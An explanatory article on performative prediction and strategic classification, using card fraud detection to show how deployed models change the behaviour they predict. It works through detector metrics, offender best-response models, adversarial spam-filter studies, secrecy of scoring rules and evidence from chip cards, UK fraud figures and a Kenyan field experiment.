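# How predictive models lose validity by changing what they predict: fraud detection and performative prediction

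## Predictions that change what they predict

Performative prediction is the branch of machine learning that studies models whose predictions change what they predict. Engineers usually fit a model to past cases and test it on others from the same source, assuming that future cases will resemble these whatever the model outputs. That assumption is fair for a model that forecasts rain, but it fails when people act on the output. A bank that expects a default will charge more for the loan, and a thief whose payment the bank refuses will try something else. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) explains that the name comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance such as "I promise" carries out an act rather than describing one.

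The effect is severe in fraud detection because some of the people a model screens want it to fail, and because acting on a prediction often destroys the evidence of whether it was right.

### A payment detector from training to decline

A hypothetical card issuer handles a million payments a month, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. The base rate, or the share of all cases that are fraud, is therefore 0.2 percent. The issuer wants a detector, a model that scores each payment for the risk of fraud, so that it can block or investigate the risky ones. Its engineers gather past payments, each with a label, the recorded true outcome. A payment is labeled "fraud" if the cardholder later disputes it, which may take weeks. The engineers fit the model to these records and choose a score above which it flags a payment.

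They test the detector on a month of payments that they kept out of the training data. It flags 3,000 payments, of which 1,500 are fraud. Precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraud, is 50 percent. Recall, the share of all fraud that the detector flags, is 1,500 out of 2,000, or 75 percent. The issuer could catch more fraud by flagging payments at a lower score, but precision would usually fall. The issuer accepts this balance, switches the detector on and starts blocking flagged payments.

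Suppose that six months later, half of the offenders have stopped targeting this issuer, and the other half have changed their habits so that more of their payments pass. The middle column below shows the effect of the first group leaving, without the second group's changes.

| | At launch | Half the offenders leave | Half leave, the rest adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds attempted per month | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
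| Base rate | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Frauds flagged | 1,500 | 750 | 400 |
| Honest payments flagged | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Precision | 50% | 33% | 21% |
| Recall | 75% | 75% | 40% |

In the middle column, the detector separates fraud from honest payments as well as it did at launch, but precision drops because there is less fraud to find while the false alarms stay constant. A manager who watched only precision would mistake this success for a failure. In the last column, precision drops further because the detector has become worse at separating fraud from honest payments. The issuer cannot read either column directly from its own records, because a payment it blocks never goes through and so never gets a label.

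Drift is any change over time in the data a model receives. When the deployed model causes the change, as in both columns, researchers call it performative drift.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

A prediction can make the outcome it predicts more likely or less likely. A loan is the usual example of the first effect. In *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the paper that founded the field, a bank estimates that an applicant has an elevated risk of default and responds with a high interest rate. The high rate makes the loan harder to repay, which raises the risk of default. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the bank's estimate is then too low, because it describes the applicant at the old rate. A model that took the interest rate as an input might solve that part of the problem.

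A traffic forecast can become wrong because drivers act on it. After a concert, with the main road partly blocked, a navigation service finds that a small country road is fastest and recommends it to everyone. Enough drivers follow the advice to jam the road, so the forecast turns out to be wrong. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, contrasts this with online recommendations, where users click on whatever the model ranks highly and so confirm the ranking.

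Whether a prediction fulfils or defeats itself often depends on how people respond to each other. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect most others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Crowds of trackers produce bank runs, while crowds of hermits produce the dynamics of traffic jams. In other cases the result depends on how a professional acts on the prediction. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, compare two hospital models. One predicts readmission soon after discharge, and a high score triggers follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital. The other predicts death, and a high score can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies.

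Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions distort a model's measured accuracy in opposite ways. The model that predicts death looks more accurate than it is, and comparing its forecasts with outcomes won't reveal the error. The readmission model looks less accurate the more readmissions it helps prevent. A payment detector's predictions are mostly self-defeating, since blocking a payment stops the fraud. But they can become self-fulfilling if the issuer counts every blocked payment as fraud when it retrains the detector, because legitimate payments blocked by mistake are then labeled as fraud.

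### Three causes of decline

The most familiar cause is adaptation, in which people change their behaviour in response to the detector. Offenders drift toward whatever earns a low score, and honest people adapt too. The survey by Kehrenberg and colleagues describes loan applicants who alter their payment patterns to score better on a credit model, and a family that buys books after learning that a model of student success uses the number of books at home. In both cases the correlation in the historical data was genuine, but people's response to the model breaks it.

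The operator's own actions can do similar damage even if nobody tries to influence the model and the applicant doesn't know it exists. Some actions hide outcomes. A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so, as Fybish and Susnjak note, its later training data may include only approved loans. Other actions change outcomes, as the high interest rate does.

Some drift would have happened even without the model. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a hospital's ageing population. For a card issuer, the cause might be a holiday season or a new kind of payment app. Such drift can change only the mix of cases, as in a summer with more foreign purchases, or it can change what a given case means, so that a pattern that once indicated fraud no longer does. Performative drift also takes both forms, which is one reason it is hard to tell from a chart of falling precision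 what caused the fall.

The cause matters because the remedies differ:

- Against outside drift, retraining on fresh data is the natural answer. The weather or the holiday calendar will not respond to the new model.
- Against adaptation, retraining gives offenders a new target. The operator has to anticipate their response, and to prefer signals that are expensive to fake.
- Where blocks hide outcomes, more frequent retraining on the same incomplete records adds no information about the blocked cases. The operator has to go and get it, for instance by random release: letting through a small random share of the payments it would have blocked.
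- Where actions change outcomes, the model has to account for the action, or the operator needs a holdout group, a randomly chosen group on which it does not act on the predictions.

Perdomo and colleagues observe that in practice operators retrain in response to drift whatever its cause. This is sensible when the drift comes from outside, but when the model itself causes the drift, retraining can be useless or harmful. The operator may not notice, because each retrained model will fit the latest data well.

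### The argument over published forecasts

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued in a 1928 book that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) summarise his reasoning in their survey *Performative Prediction*, any forecast with enough authority and reach causes economic activity that alters the outcome. Morgenstern illustrated the problem with Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty by train. If Holmes plans to ride to Dover, Moriarty will expect this and wait there, so Holmes should get off early. But Moriarty can foresee that too, and the reasoning has no natural end.

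In Merton (1948), *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false definition of a situation that evokes behaviour which makes it come true. In his example, depositors hear a rumour that a solvent bank is insolvent, rush to withdraw their money and ruin the bank. Predictions of the return of Halley's comet, however, do not affect its orbit. Merton warned that a self-fulfilling prophecy sustains a "reign of error", since the prophet can cite events as proof. In a footnote, he named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", but did not discuss it further.

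Merton's main example bears directly on screening. White trade unionists excluded Black workers on the ground that they were strikebreakers. The excluded workers had little choice but to take strikebreaking jobs, which the unionists then cited as evidence for their view. Merton argued that the exclusion caused the strikebreaking, noting that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries where the unions admitted Black workers. The unionists' records could have been accurate and still misleading, because their own rule had produced the behaviour they recorded. Only changing the rule could reveal this, and random release relies on the same logic.

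In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about market prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about election polls, answered Morgenstern's pessimism in separate papers. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which change nothing because nobody hears them. Let p be the published forecast and R(p) the outcome that follows its publication. The forecast is correct if R(p) = p. Suppose that both are vote shares between 0 and 1. Then R(0) ≥ 0 and R(1) ≤ 1, so the gap R(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1. If R is continuous, the gap must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, so at least one forecast comes true after publication. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same conclusion for systems with many variables.

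Suppose that on the country road, a forecast of p minutes leads to a real driving time of 70 − 1.5p minutes. A forecast of 20 fills the road and the drive takes 40 minutes, while a forecast of 40 empties it and the drive takes 10. A forecast of 28 comes true, but a service that started at 20 and published each day's driving time as the next day's forecast would not find it. Its forecasts would go from 20 to 40 to 10 and keep swinging wider. Palacio-Vera stresses that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model has to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast, so a correct forecast may exist without anyone being able to find it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, weakened the result further. In his model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may fail to exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of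 data.

Continuity is also a strong condition. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that it fails whenever people act on a threshold, as doctors do when they treat every patient above a certain risk. Card issuers also act on thresholds. Suppose 60 percent of a group of payments will end in fraud if nobody intervenes, and the issuer phones the cardholder whenever the score is 50 percent or higher, which cuts the fraud rate to 20 percent. Any score below 50 percent then leads to a fraud rate of 60 percent, and any score of 50 percent or higher leads to a rate of 20 percent, so no score matches the fraud rate that follows it.

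Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster who may randomise can always find predictions that match outcomes on average, however people respond. Such predictions can still be poor. In the phone-call example, the issuer could score the payments just under 50 percent three times out of four and exactly 50 percent otherwise. Fraud would then average 50 percent, as scored, which is far higher than the 20 percent the issuer could have had by phoning everyone. Perdomo also constructed an example in which the predictions match outcomes but explain none of the variation between cases.

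### Goodhart, Lucas and what performative prediction adds

Two later ideas from economics concern rules and policies more than forecasts. Charles Goodhart, writing on British monetary policy in 1975, held that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. The idea is better known in a later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that the parameters of large economic models reflect decisions people made under a particular policy. People decide differently under a new policy, so a government cannot use the old parameters to predict its effects. A common illustration is Fort Knox, the American gold depository, which has never been robbed. A naive reading of the data would suggest dismissing the guards. An issuer whose detection rule has ended some type of fraud risks the same mistake when it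 uses recent data to decide whether it still needs the rule.

Adaptation to a fraud detector is close to a textbook case of Goodhart's law, but Kehrenberg and colleagues resist treating performative prediction as a new name for that law, because the forecast in the country road example fails even though the drivers are not gaming anything. The loan example suggests another difference, since a performative prediction may strengthen the pattern it relies on, while Goodhart's law describes patterns that break down. Goodhart's law also doesn't quantify the effect. Performative prediction replaces the fixed source of data with a function from models to the data they bring about, so researchers can ask how strong the feedback is and whether retraining will ever settle.

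Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also distinguish machine learning from the problem in the 1954 papers, where Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon dealt with one central forecast of one aggregate number, such as a price or a vote share. A machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for each person, and people can respond by changing its input features as well as the outcome. For example, an offender can change the features by splitting one large purchase into several small ones while still committing the same crime.

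## How fraudsters respond to a detector

A detector makes fraud harder. An offender whose payments used to go through now has to disguise them, move them to a less defended channel or give up. Strategic classification, the branch of machine learning that studies people who alter their data to get a better decision, models this choice as weighing what each option gains the offender against the effort and money it takes.

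### The offender's best response

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, assume that anyone who faces a classifier picks whatever leaves them best off. In general form, this best response is

x′ = argmax over z of [u(z) − c(z, x)]

Here x is the payment the offender would have made without a detector, described by features such as its amount, time and place, and z is any version the offender could submit. The gain from submitting z is u(z), which depends on whether the detector lets z through. The cost of turning x into z is c(z, x), which is zero if the offender changes nothing. "Argmax" means the z with the largest gain after costs, and x′ is that z. Because z can also be a payment through another channel or no payment at all, the formula covers all three responses.

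Suppose an issuer blocks every payment that scores above 50 out of 100. A successful fraud yields £200, and lowering a score by 10 points costs the offender £50. Disguising a fraud that would score 60 then costs £50 and leaves a profit of £150, while disguising one that would score 80 costs £150 and leaves £50. At 90 the disguise costs £200 and the offender breaks even, so disguising a blocked fraud is profitable only if it would otherwise score below 90.

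If the offender could instead make a £100 profit by attacking another issuer with weaker defences, only frauds scoring below 70 would be worth disguising at the first issuer. The offender would move the rest to the second issuer, so the first issuer's losses would fall and the second's would rise.

Real fraudsters do not have a known cost for each change they could make. Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, describe the problem from inside the travel site Booking.com. A fraudster whom the site blocks is likely to keep modifying the attack until it succeeds, more by trial and error than by calculation. Fraudsters also control the model's features only indirectly, through what they do on the site, so some changes may be impossible. Tax and colleagues add that the field has limited insight into how fraudsters respond. An operator who uses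 the formula is therefore mostly guessing at u and c.

### What it takes to stop disguised fraud

The offender in the example will pay to lower the score by at most 40 points, because £200 buys 40 points at £5 each. To stop every fraud that would have scored above 50 without disguise, the issuer must therefore lower its threshold from 50 to 10. The new threshold also blocks payments from honest customers who score between 10 and 50, which the old one let through.

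Whether this is worth doing depends on how many such customers there are. The issuer in the opening example has a million payments a month and 2,000 frauds. Suppose that without any disguise, 1,500 frauds would score above 50, 900 above 70 and 300 above 90. Among honest payments, 1,500 score above 50, 6,000 above 30 and 40,000 above 10.

| Threshold | Frauds stopped after offenders adapt | Honest payments blocked |
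|---|---|---|
| 50 | 300 | 1,500 |
| 30 | 900 | 6,000 |
| 10 | 1,500 | 40,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 50 to 30 stops 600 more frauds, worth £120,000, and blocks 4,500 more honest payments. That pays off if a wrongful block costs the issuer less than about £27. Lowering it further to 10 stops another 600 frauds but blocks 34,000 more honest payments, so it pays off only if a wrongful block costs less than about £3.50. Most issuers would probably stop well short of 10 and accept some disguised fraud.

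The issuer can also make the detector more expensive to evade. If it used signals that cost twice as much to fake, £200 would change a score by only 20 points, and a threshold of 30 would stop all 1,500 frauds while blocking 6,000 honest payments instead of 40,000. Halving what a successful fraud yields, for instance with a lower payment limit, would have the same effect.

### Reacting to offenders or anticipating them

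*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models the operator of a spam filter and a spammer taking turns. The operator first trains the filter as if nobody were tampering with the data. For each message, the spammer then finds the change that would get it past the filter with the least loss to the spammer, and makes that change if the loss is smaller than the value of delivering the message. The operator responds by building a new filter that accounts for these changes. To judge an incoming message, the new filter adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that the spammer would have turned into that message.

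Dalvi and colleagues compared an ordinary spam filter with one designed to catch disguised spam. They used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list, and a simulated spammer who could add up to 20 words to each message. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the spammer adapted and all 481 afterwards. The filter designed for disguise missed 93. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the other missed 164. These results show what is possible under ideal conditions, since the second filter was built with exact information about how difficult each change was for the spammer and how the spammer chose among them.

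The prepared filter also blocked fewer legitimate messages, because spammers who disguise nearly everything rarely send plain spam. A message that looks like plain spam is therefore more likely to be legitimate. A filter that relies on this is safe only as long as spammers keep disguising their messages.

When the researchers let the game continue, it never reached a stable state. The retrained filter counted the spammer's camouflage words as signs of spam, so the spammer switched to others. The abandoned words then disappeared from spam, and after the next round of training the filter again counted them as signs of legitimate email. The filter's performance alternated between two levels, much as the traffic forecasts for the country road overshot in both directions.

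An operator can instead work out how offenders would respond to each rule it might adopt, measure the rule's performance on the data after that response, and commit to the best rule. The table of thresholds above is a small example of this calculation. In performative prediction, a model chosen this way is called performatively optimal. Economists call the situation a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it and reacts.

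Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, argued for this approach over two older ones. The first assumes the adversary wants to do the operator as much harm as possible. They considered this too pessimistic, because a fraudster's goal, profit, is not the exact opposite of the operator's. The second assumes both sides choose at the same time and looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side gains by changing only its own. This equilibrium offers no guarantee if the adversary can test the detector before acting.

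They trained filters on the oldest messages in four email collections and tested them on later ones. On the three collections that spanned several years, the Stackelberg filters beat ordinary filters, though their advantage shrank as the filters received more training data. On the fourth, which covered about three months, most methods performed about equally well. The senders were real, unlike the simulated spammer of 2004, but some of the change in the email over the years would have happened without any filter.

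Moving first mattered little in these tests. The best Stackelberg filter did significantly better than the Nash filter in 16 comparisons and significantly worse in 14. Against a Stackelberg filter that assumed a purely harmful adversary, it did better in 48 comparisons and worse in 9. Modelling the adversary's motives correctly seems to have mattered more than modelling the order of play.

Hardt and colleagues' main result is that an operator can compute the best rule efficiently when costs are separable, meaning that the cost of a change is a value for the end point minus a value for the starting point. Going from 50 books at home to 100, for example, costs the price of 50 books. Anyone the rule rejects will aim for the accepted case that is cheapest to reach, so the other accepted cases don't affect who gets in. The operator therefore loses nothing by accepting every case that costs at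 least as much to reach as the cheapest one. The operator then has only one threshold to choose, and can test each candidate on past data, allowing for how far people will move.

For general cost functions, they proved that even closely approximating the best rule is NP-hard, which means no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding even a local optimum is at least as hard as a large class of local search problems with no known efficient solution.

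Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on 7,076 reviews from the Brazilian site Apontador, half of them spam. They assumed that a spammer can change a review's length at almost no cost but loses money by removing a link or a phone number. Their classifier beat a standard one under simulated gaming, even when the gaming was slight and the assumed costs were partly wrong. They acknowledged that these costs were rough guesses, so the experiment supports the general approach more than any particular set of numbers.

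### The cost to honest people

The result for separable costs depends on honest people adapting as readily as everyone else. A creditworthy applicant who falls short of a stricter rule makes the effort to meet it, so the lender can tighten the rule and still accept them. Someone buying groceries doesn't know their fraud score and won't spend £100 to lower it. Models in which only offenders adapt, such as that of Dalvi and colleagues or the one in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), fit payments more closely. In these models, a stricter rule turns honest people away instead of making them work harder to meet it. Tax and colleagues give cancelled purchases and disabled accounts as typical harms.

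A detector also burdens honest people when they adapt to it. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines social burden as the average effort or expense that people who deserve a positive decision would need to get one. As an institution raises its threshold to counter gaming, its accuracy improves up to a point and then declines, while the burden never falls. The paper proves, for a broad class of cost functions, that any rule more accurate than the one that ignores gaming also imposes a higher burden. The Stackelberg solution has the highest accuracy and the highest burden of all the rules worth considering.

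The burden can also be unequal. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Under a simple assumption about how hard it is to raise a score, the gap in burden between the two groups widened each time the threshold rose. The same could happen with payments if the honest customers who score between 10 and 50 come mostly from one group, such as recent migrants who send money abroad.

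Milli and colleagues suggest tightening a classifier gradually when people need time to learn how it works. That advice suits the card issuer, because a threshold of 50 stops 1,500 frauds while no offender has yet learned to disguise a payment. Lowering the threshold straight to 10 would block 38,500 more honest payments a month, mainly to defeat disguises that nobody has tried yet.

### The case for and against secrecy

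The models of Dalvi, Brückner and Scheffer, and Hardt all assume that the offender knows how the detector works. Dalvi and colleagues conceded that this was unlikely in practice, and Podimata (2025) calls it "far from the truth" in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, a survey of the field. No single model of partial knowledge has replaced this assumption.

One defence of the assumption is that classifiers are hard to keep secret. Hardt and colleagues write that "secrecy is not a robust solution", since information may leak and outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions. In some applications, regulation also requires openness. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions a German project that collected people's data to reverse-engineer the credit agency SCHUFA's scoring formula.

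Ghalme and colleagues argued that keeping a classifier's rule secret can hurt its operator even if the rule never leaks. They define the "price of opacity" as the classifier's error when people respond to their own guess at the rule, minus its error when they respond to the rule itself. This difference can be large even if the guess is nearly right. People who adapt change only as much as they think they must, so they cluster at the boundary they guessed, where a small error in the guess can decide whether they pass. In experiments on loan requests, the difference was sometimes large, and secrecy did the most harm to applicants with few social connections to learn from. The difference can also be negative, in which case secrecy helps the operator.

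Keeping the rule secret should usually reduce errors in payment fraud detection. Secrecy changes the result only for people who would have passed had they known the rule. In lending, many of these people are creditworthy, so rejecting them is an error. If only offenders adapt, everyone in this group is an offender and every one of these rejections is correct. For a given detector, an offender who has to guess the rule can never do better than one who knows it, so the detector performs at least as well against offenders who guess as against those who know.

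Secrecy still makes it harder to choose a detector, because an issuer that doesn't know what offenders believe can't predict what they will do. The difficulty grows when the rule keeps changing. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) analyses people who cannot see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. Hiding the rule can multiply the operator's worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ sets how much weight older rules keep. With γ = 0.9, that is a factor of ten. The typical increase could be much smaller.

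An operator can also disclose only part of the information about its rule. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026), Hikri and Rosenfeld study an operator that announces a set of possible rules and privately uses one. The cautious people in their model adapt only if they can satisfy every rule in the set. A larger set therefore discourages gaming, but for a given rule it also raises the burden on honest people who want to be sure of passing. Hikri and Rosenfeld conclude that a moderate amount of ambiguity works best.

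Suppose the card issuer announces that its threshold is between 30 and 50, and actually uses 50. A cautious offender has to lower a fraud's score to 30 to be sure it passes, so only frauds scoring up to 70 are worth disguising. The issuer stops 900 frauds, as many as with a threshold of 30, and still blocks only 1,500 honest payments. This works because honest customers don't react to the announcement. In Hikri and Rosenfeld's setting, where honest people adapt too, ambiguity about the threshold alone had only a limited effect. The tactic also depends on offenders fearing failure, and someone with a hundred stolen card numbers can lose a few to find out where the threshold is.

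### Why deterrence lowers precision

As in the opening example, precision falls when offenders give up, even if the detector separates fraud from honest payments as well as before. The size of the fall depends on the base rate b, the recall r and the false-positive rate f, which is the share of honest payments that the detector flags:

precision = rb / [rb + f(1 − b)]

At a base rate of 1 percent, 100,000 payments include 1,000 frauds. A detector with a recall of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent flags 800 of them, along with 495 honest payments, so its precision is about 62 percent. If deterrence cuts the base rate to 0.2 percent, the detector flags 160 of the 200 remaining frauds and 499 honest payments, and its precision drops to about 24 percent. To restore 62 percent precision at the same recall, the issuer would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.1 percent.

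This calculation assumes that the offenders who leave are a random selection, but the best-response formula suggests that the frauds that cost the most to disguise become unprofitable first. Those are also the ones the detector catches most easily, so recall among the remaining frauds should fall as well. In the extreme case, fully informed offenders never submit a payment that they know the issuer will block. Facing a threshold of 50, they would abandon the 300 frauds that score above 90 and disguise the rest. The detector would catch nothing, and every payment it blocked would be honest. Switching it off would still bring back 300 frauds a month, so an issuer that judged the detector only by the frauds it catches would miss its deterrent effect.

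A fairer account would include the frauds the detector deterred. In the calculation above, the fall in the base rate means 800 fewer attempts per 100,000 payments, five times the 160 frauds the detector still flags. The issuer can credit the detector with all 800 only if nothing else drove the offenders away. If they moved to another issuer, the total amount of fraud may not have changed.

A falling base rate also changes what a score means. Tax and colleagues note that rapid changes in the fraud rate make it hard to keep scores in line with actual probabilities. If the base rate falls from 1 percent to 0.2 percent and the remaining frauds look the same as before, a payment that had a 60 percent chance of being fraud now has only about a 23 percent chance. An issuer that blocks any payment with at least an even chance of being fraud will let this one through once it corrects its scores for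 the lower base rate, and offenders who had given up will find fraud profitable again.

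## Evidence that people adapt to defences and scoring rules

The models in the previous section assume that offenders respond to a detector, but there are few good measurements of how strongly and quickly they respond. Banks seldom run public experiments on their defences. When a bank tightens a rule, shopping habits, laws and the tools that criminals can buy are also changing. If one type of fraud falls and another rises, offenders may have moved to an easier target, which is called displacement, or the two trends may be unrelated. Much of the evidence also concerns fixed controls, such as chips in payment cards, rather than predictive models.

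### Chip cards and online fraud

Chip cards make counterfeiting harder without predicting fraud. A magnetic stripe carries the same data at every payment, so a thief who copies it can make a working counterfeit, whereas a chip produces a new code each time. The chip doesn't protect card-not-present payments, which are made online or by phone, because a thief needs only the card's details. If offenders go where defences are weakest, chip cards should push fraud online.

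Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, a briefing from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, writes that card-not-present fraud rates rose significantly in many countries during the 2000s, immediately after they adopted chip cards, but does not give the size of the increases. In the UK, where shops switched from signatures to chip and PIN in the middle of that decade, annual losses from card-not-present fraud roughly doubled between 2004 and 2008. But people also bought far more online in those years, which raises losses even if no offender changes target. In Australia and France, the rate has been falling since the mid-2010s, though it stayed above 0.2 percent of spending until 2019 in Australia and 2020 in France. Hayashi attributes the decline to stricter identity checks and fraud models based on machine learning, among other measures.

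The United States began its switch to chip cards late, in 2015, and Hayashi found no comparable surge there. On the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks, fraud on remote purchases with non-prepaid debit cards rose from 14.3 cents per $100 spent in 2013 to 16.9 cents in 2015. The rate then rose by less than 2 cents by 2017 and by slightly more than 2 cents by 2019, so it grew faster just before the chips arrived than just after. On smaller networks such as STAR, NYCE and Pulse, the rate quadrupled from 2.1 to 8.5 cents before the switch, rose by less than 3 cents in the next two years and then fell.

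The fraud rate is a better measure here than total losses because remote spending on the larger networks grew from $360 billion in 2011 to $1.8 trillion in 2021. A researcher who counted only dollars lost would have found a steep rise in online fraud and might have blamed the chips for it.

Hayashi suggests two reasons why American fraudsters stayed put. In-person fraud remained easy, because cards kept their magnetic stripes and a thief with a stolen card often didn't need a PIN. American firms had also built fairly advanced defences for online payments by 2015, whereas countries that switched in the early 2000s lacked them at the time. Both reasons fit the best-response model, in which fraudsters move only if the new target becomes more profitable than the old one. But both were proposed after the fact, and a single national series can't show how much each contributed.

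Later data support the idea that in-person fraud stayed easy. Hayashi (2026), in *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates*, puts in-person fraud on the larger networks at 14.2 cents per $100 in 2023, compared with 1.0 in Australia and 0.7 in the European Economic Area. Remote fraud rates kept rising. On the smaller networks, which carry only 5 percent of remote debit spending, the remote rate jumped by more than 10 cents between 2021 and 2023. If fraud were being displaced, one kind should fall as the other rises. That happened on the larger networks over those two years, but on the smaller ones both kinds rose. A jump six to eight years after the switch to chips is also hard to attribute to them.

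These figures don't establish cause, because each compares a country with itself at an earlier date. The American data are also collected only every second year, so a short surge between surveys could go unrecorded.

### British fraud losses in 2025

The latest British figures look more like displacement. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts total losses in 2025 at £1.28 billion, 4 percent more than in 2024. Losses from unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal makes a payment without the account holder's consent, fell 5 percent to £703 million, although the number of cases rose 11 percent to 3.8 million. Losses from authorised fraud, in which a criminal tricks the account holder into sending the money, rose 19 percent to £576 million. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, wants technology and telecoms companies to share the cost of fraud, so it has an interest in arguing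 that banks' defences work and that criminals have moved to other companies' platforms.

Unauthorised fraud now consists of many small cases. The average loss per case of remote card fraud fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025. UK Finance interprets this as criminals targeting more people to steal the same total. That may be right, but a case covers all the fraud on one card, so the average also falls if banks block stolen cards sooner, with no change in what criminals attempt.

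One-time passcodes give better evidence of adaptation. Banks began asking customers to confirm some online payments with a code, and criminals now trick customers into giving them the code. Criminals had no reason to seek these codes before banks used them, so the trick is a response to the defence. UK Finance bases its description of the trick on intelligence from its members and doesn't say how many cases involve a passcode.

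Authorised fraud has changed the most. In some scams the victim means to pay someone genuine, such as a solicitor, and the criminal diverts the money. In others the victim means to pay the criminal, for instance for a fake investment or for goods that never arrive. Adding up UK Finance's figures for each type of scam gives these losses:

| £ million | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal diverts a payment meant for someone else | 220 | 160 | 139 |
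| Victim means to pay the criminal | 200 | 324 | 437 |

Banks can catch some diverted payments by checking whether the name on the account matches the name the customer typed, and by showing a warning. Neither step helps much when the customer believes in the investment, so criminals had a reason to change scams. Losses from diverted payments fell by £21 million in 2025, while losses from the other scams rose by £113 million. If the whole £21 million had moved to the other scams, it would account for less than a fifth of the rise. Adding the £41 million fall in unauthorised losses brings the share to a little over half. Switching could explain more of the rise than this, since criminals who change methods may earn more than before, but a large part of the rise probably has other sources.

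Part of the 2025 rise comes from frauds that began earlier, because people can take years to realise that an investment was fake, and UK Finance counts a loss in the year when a bank confirms the fraud. UK Finance doubts that this delay explains the whole increase. Since October 2024, banks have also had to reimburse many victims, which may have led more of them to report.

Artificial intelligence may also explain some of the growth in scams. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, the detection companies BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin write that criminals use it to personalise and automate their attacks and to impersonate people convincingly. BioCatch recorded 62 percent more scam attempts in 2025 at nine British institutions, but that figure doesn't separate attempts that used AI from those that didn't. Both companies also have a commercial interest in the threat because they sell fraud detection.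 Still, if AI makes deception easier, scams would have grown even if banks hadn't changed their defences. UK Finance also notes that investment scams worry banks and police from Canada to Malaysia, and British controls are unlikely to explain that.

Displacement and cheaper deception can work together, because defences make the old crime less profitable while cheaper deception makes the new one more profitable. Comparing banks that introduced the same check at different times could help separate the two effects. National totals cannot separate them, and they also combine the effects of predictive models with those of name checks, warnings and advertising campaigns.

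### A field experiment in Kenya

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in Nairobi, where researchers built a predictive scoring rule and randomly chose who would learn how it worked. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) recruited 1,557 smartphone owners and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, including how many calls and texts they made. The app imitated lenders, common in Kenya, that score applicants on such data. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid cash instead. In some weeks, a participant could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app predicted from their phone use that they had a high income.

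The researchers first measured how hard each habit was to change by offering randomly chosen payments for a single behaviour. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the study, reports that each extra US cent per text led participants to send about 25 more texts a week. An extra cent for each person they called during working hours raised the number of people called by only half a person. The strategic models of the previous section mostly assume, rather than measure, how hard it is for people to change their data.

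The main test randomly varied whether participants faced a standard scoring formula or one the researchers had adjusted for expected gaming, and whether the app hid or disclosed the formula. When disclosing it, the app showed a plain sentence, such as 5 shillings more for every ten calls, and a calculator with sliders. Disclosure made the standard formula's predictions 23 percent worse (standard error 5.9 points) and the adjusted formula's 9.3 percent worse (standard error 4.2 points). In the 2020 version, the standard formula's typical error rose from $4.00 to $4.93, on payments that averaged a little over $3. The estimates differ between versions, and Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, reported losses of 17 and 6 percent.

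Because the experiment randomised who saw the formula, it shows that disclosure caused the loss of accuracy. When the app asked participants to act like high earners, those who had to guess the formula made fewer calls and sent more texts, the opposite of what the formula rewarded. Those who saw the formula made about 12 more calls and sent about 16 fewer texts than usual. The standard errors are almost as large as these changes or larger, so the loss of accuracy is better established than any particular change in behaviour.

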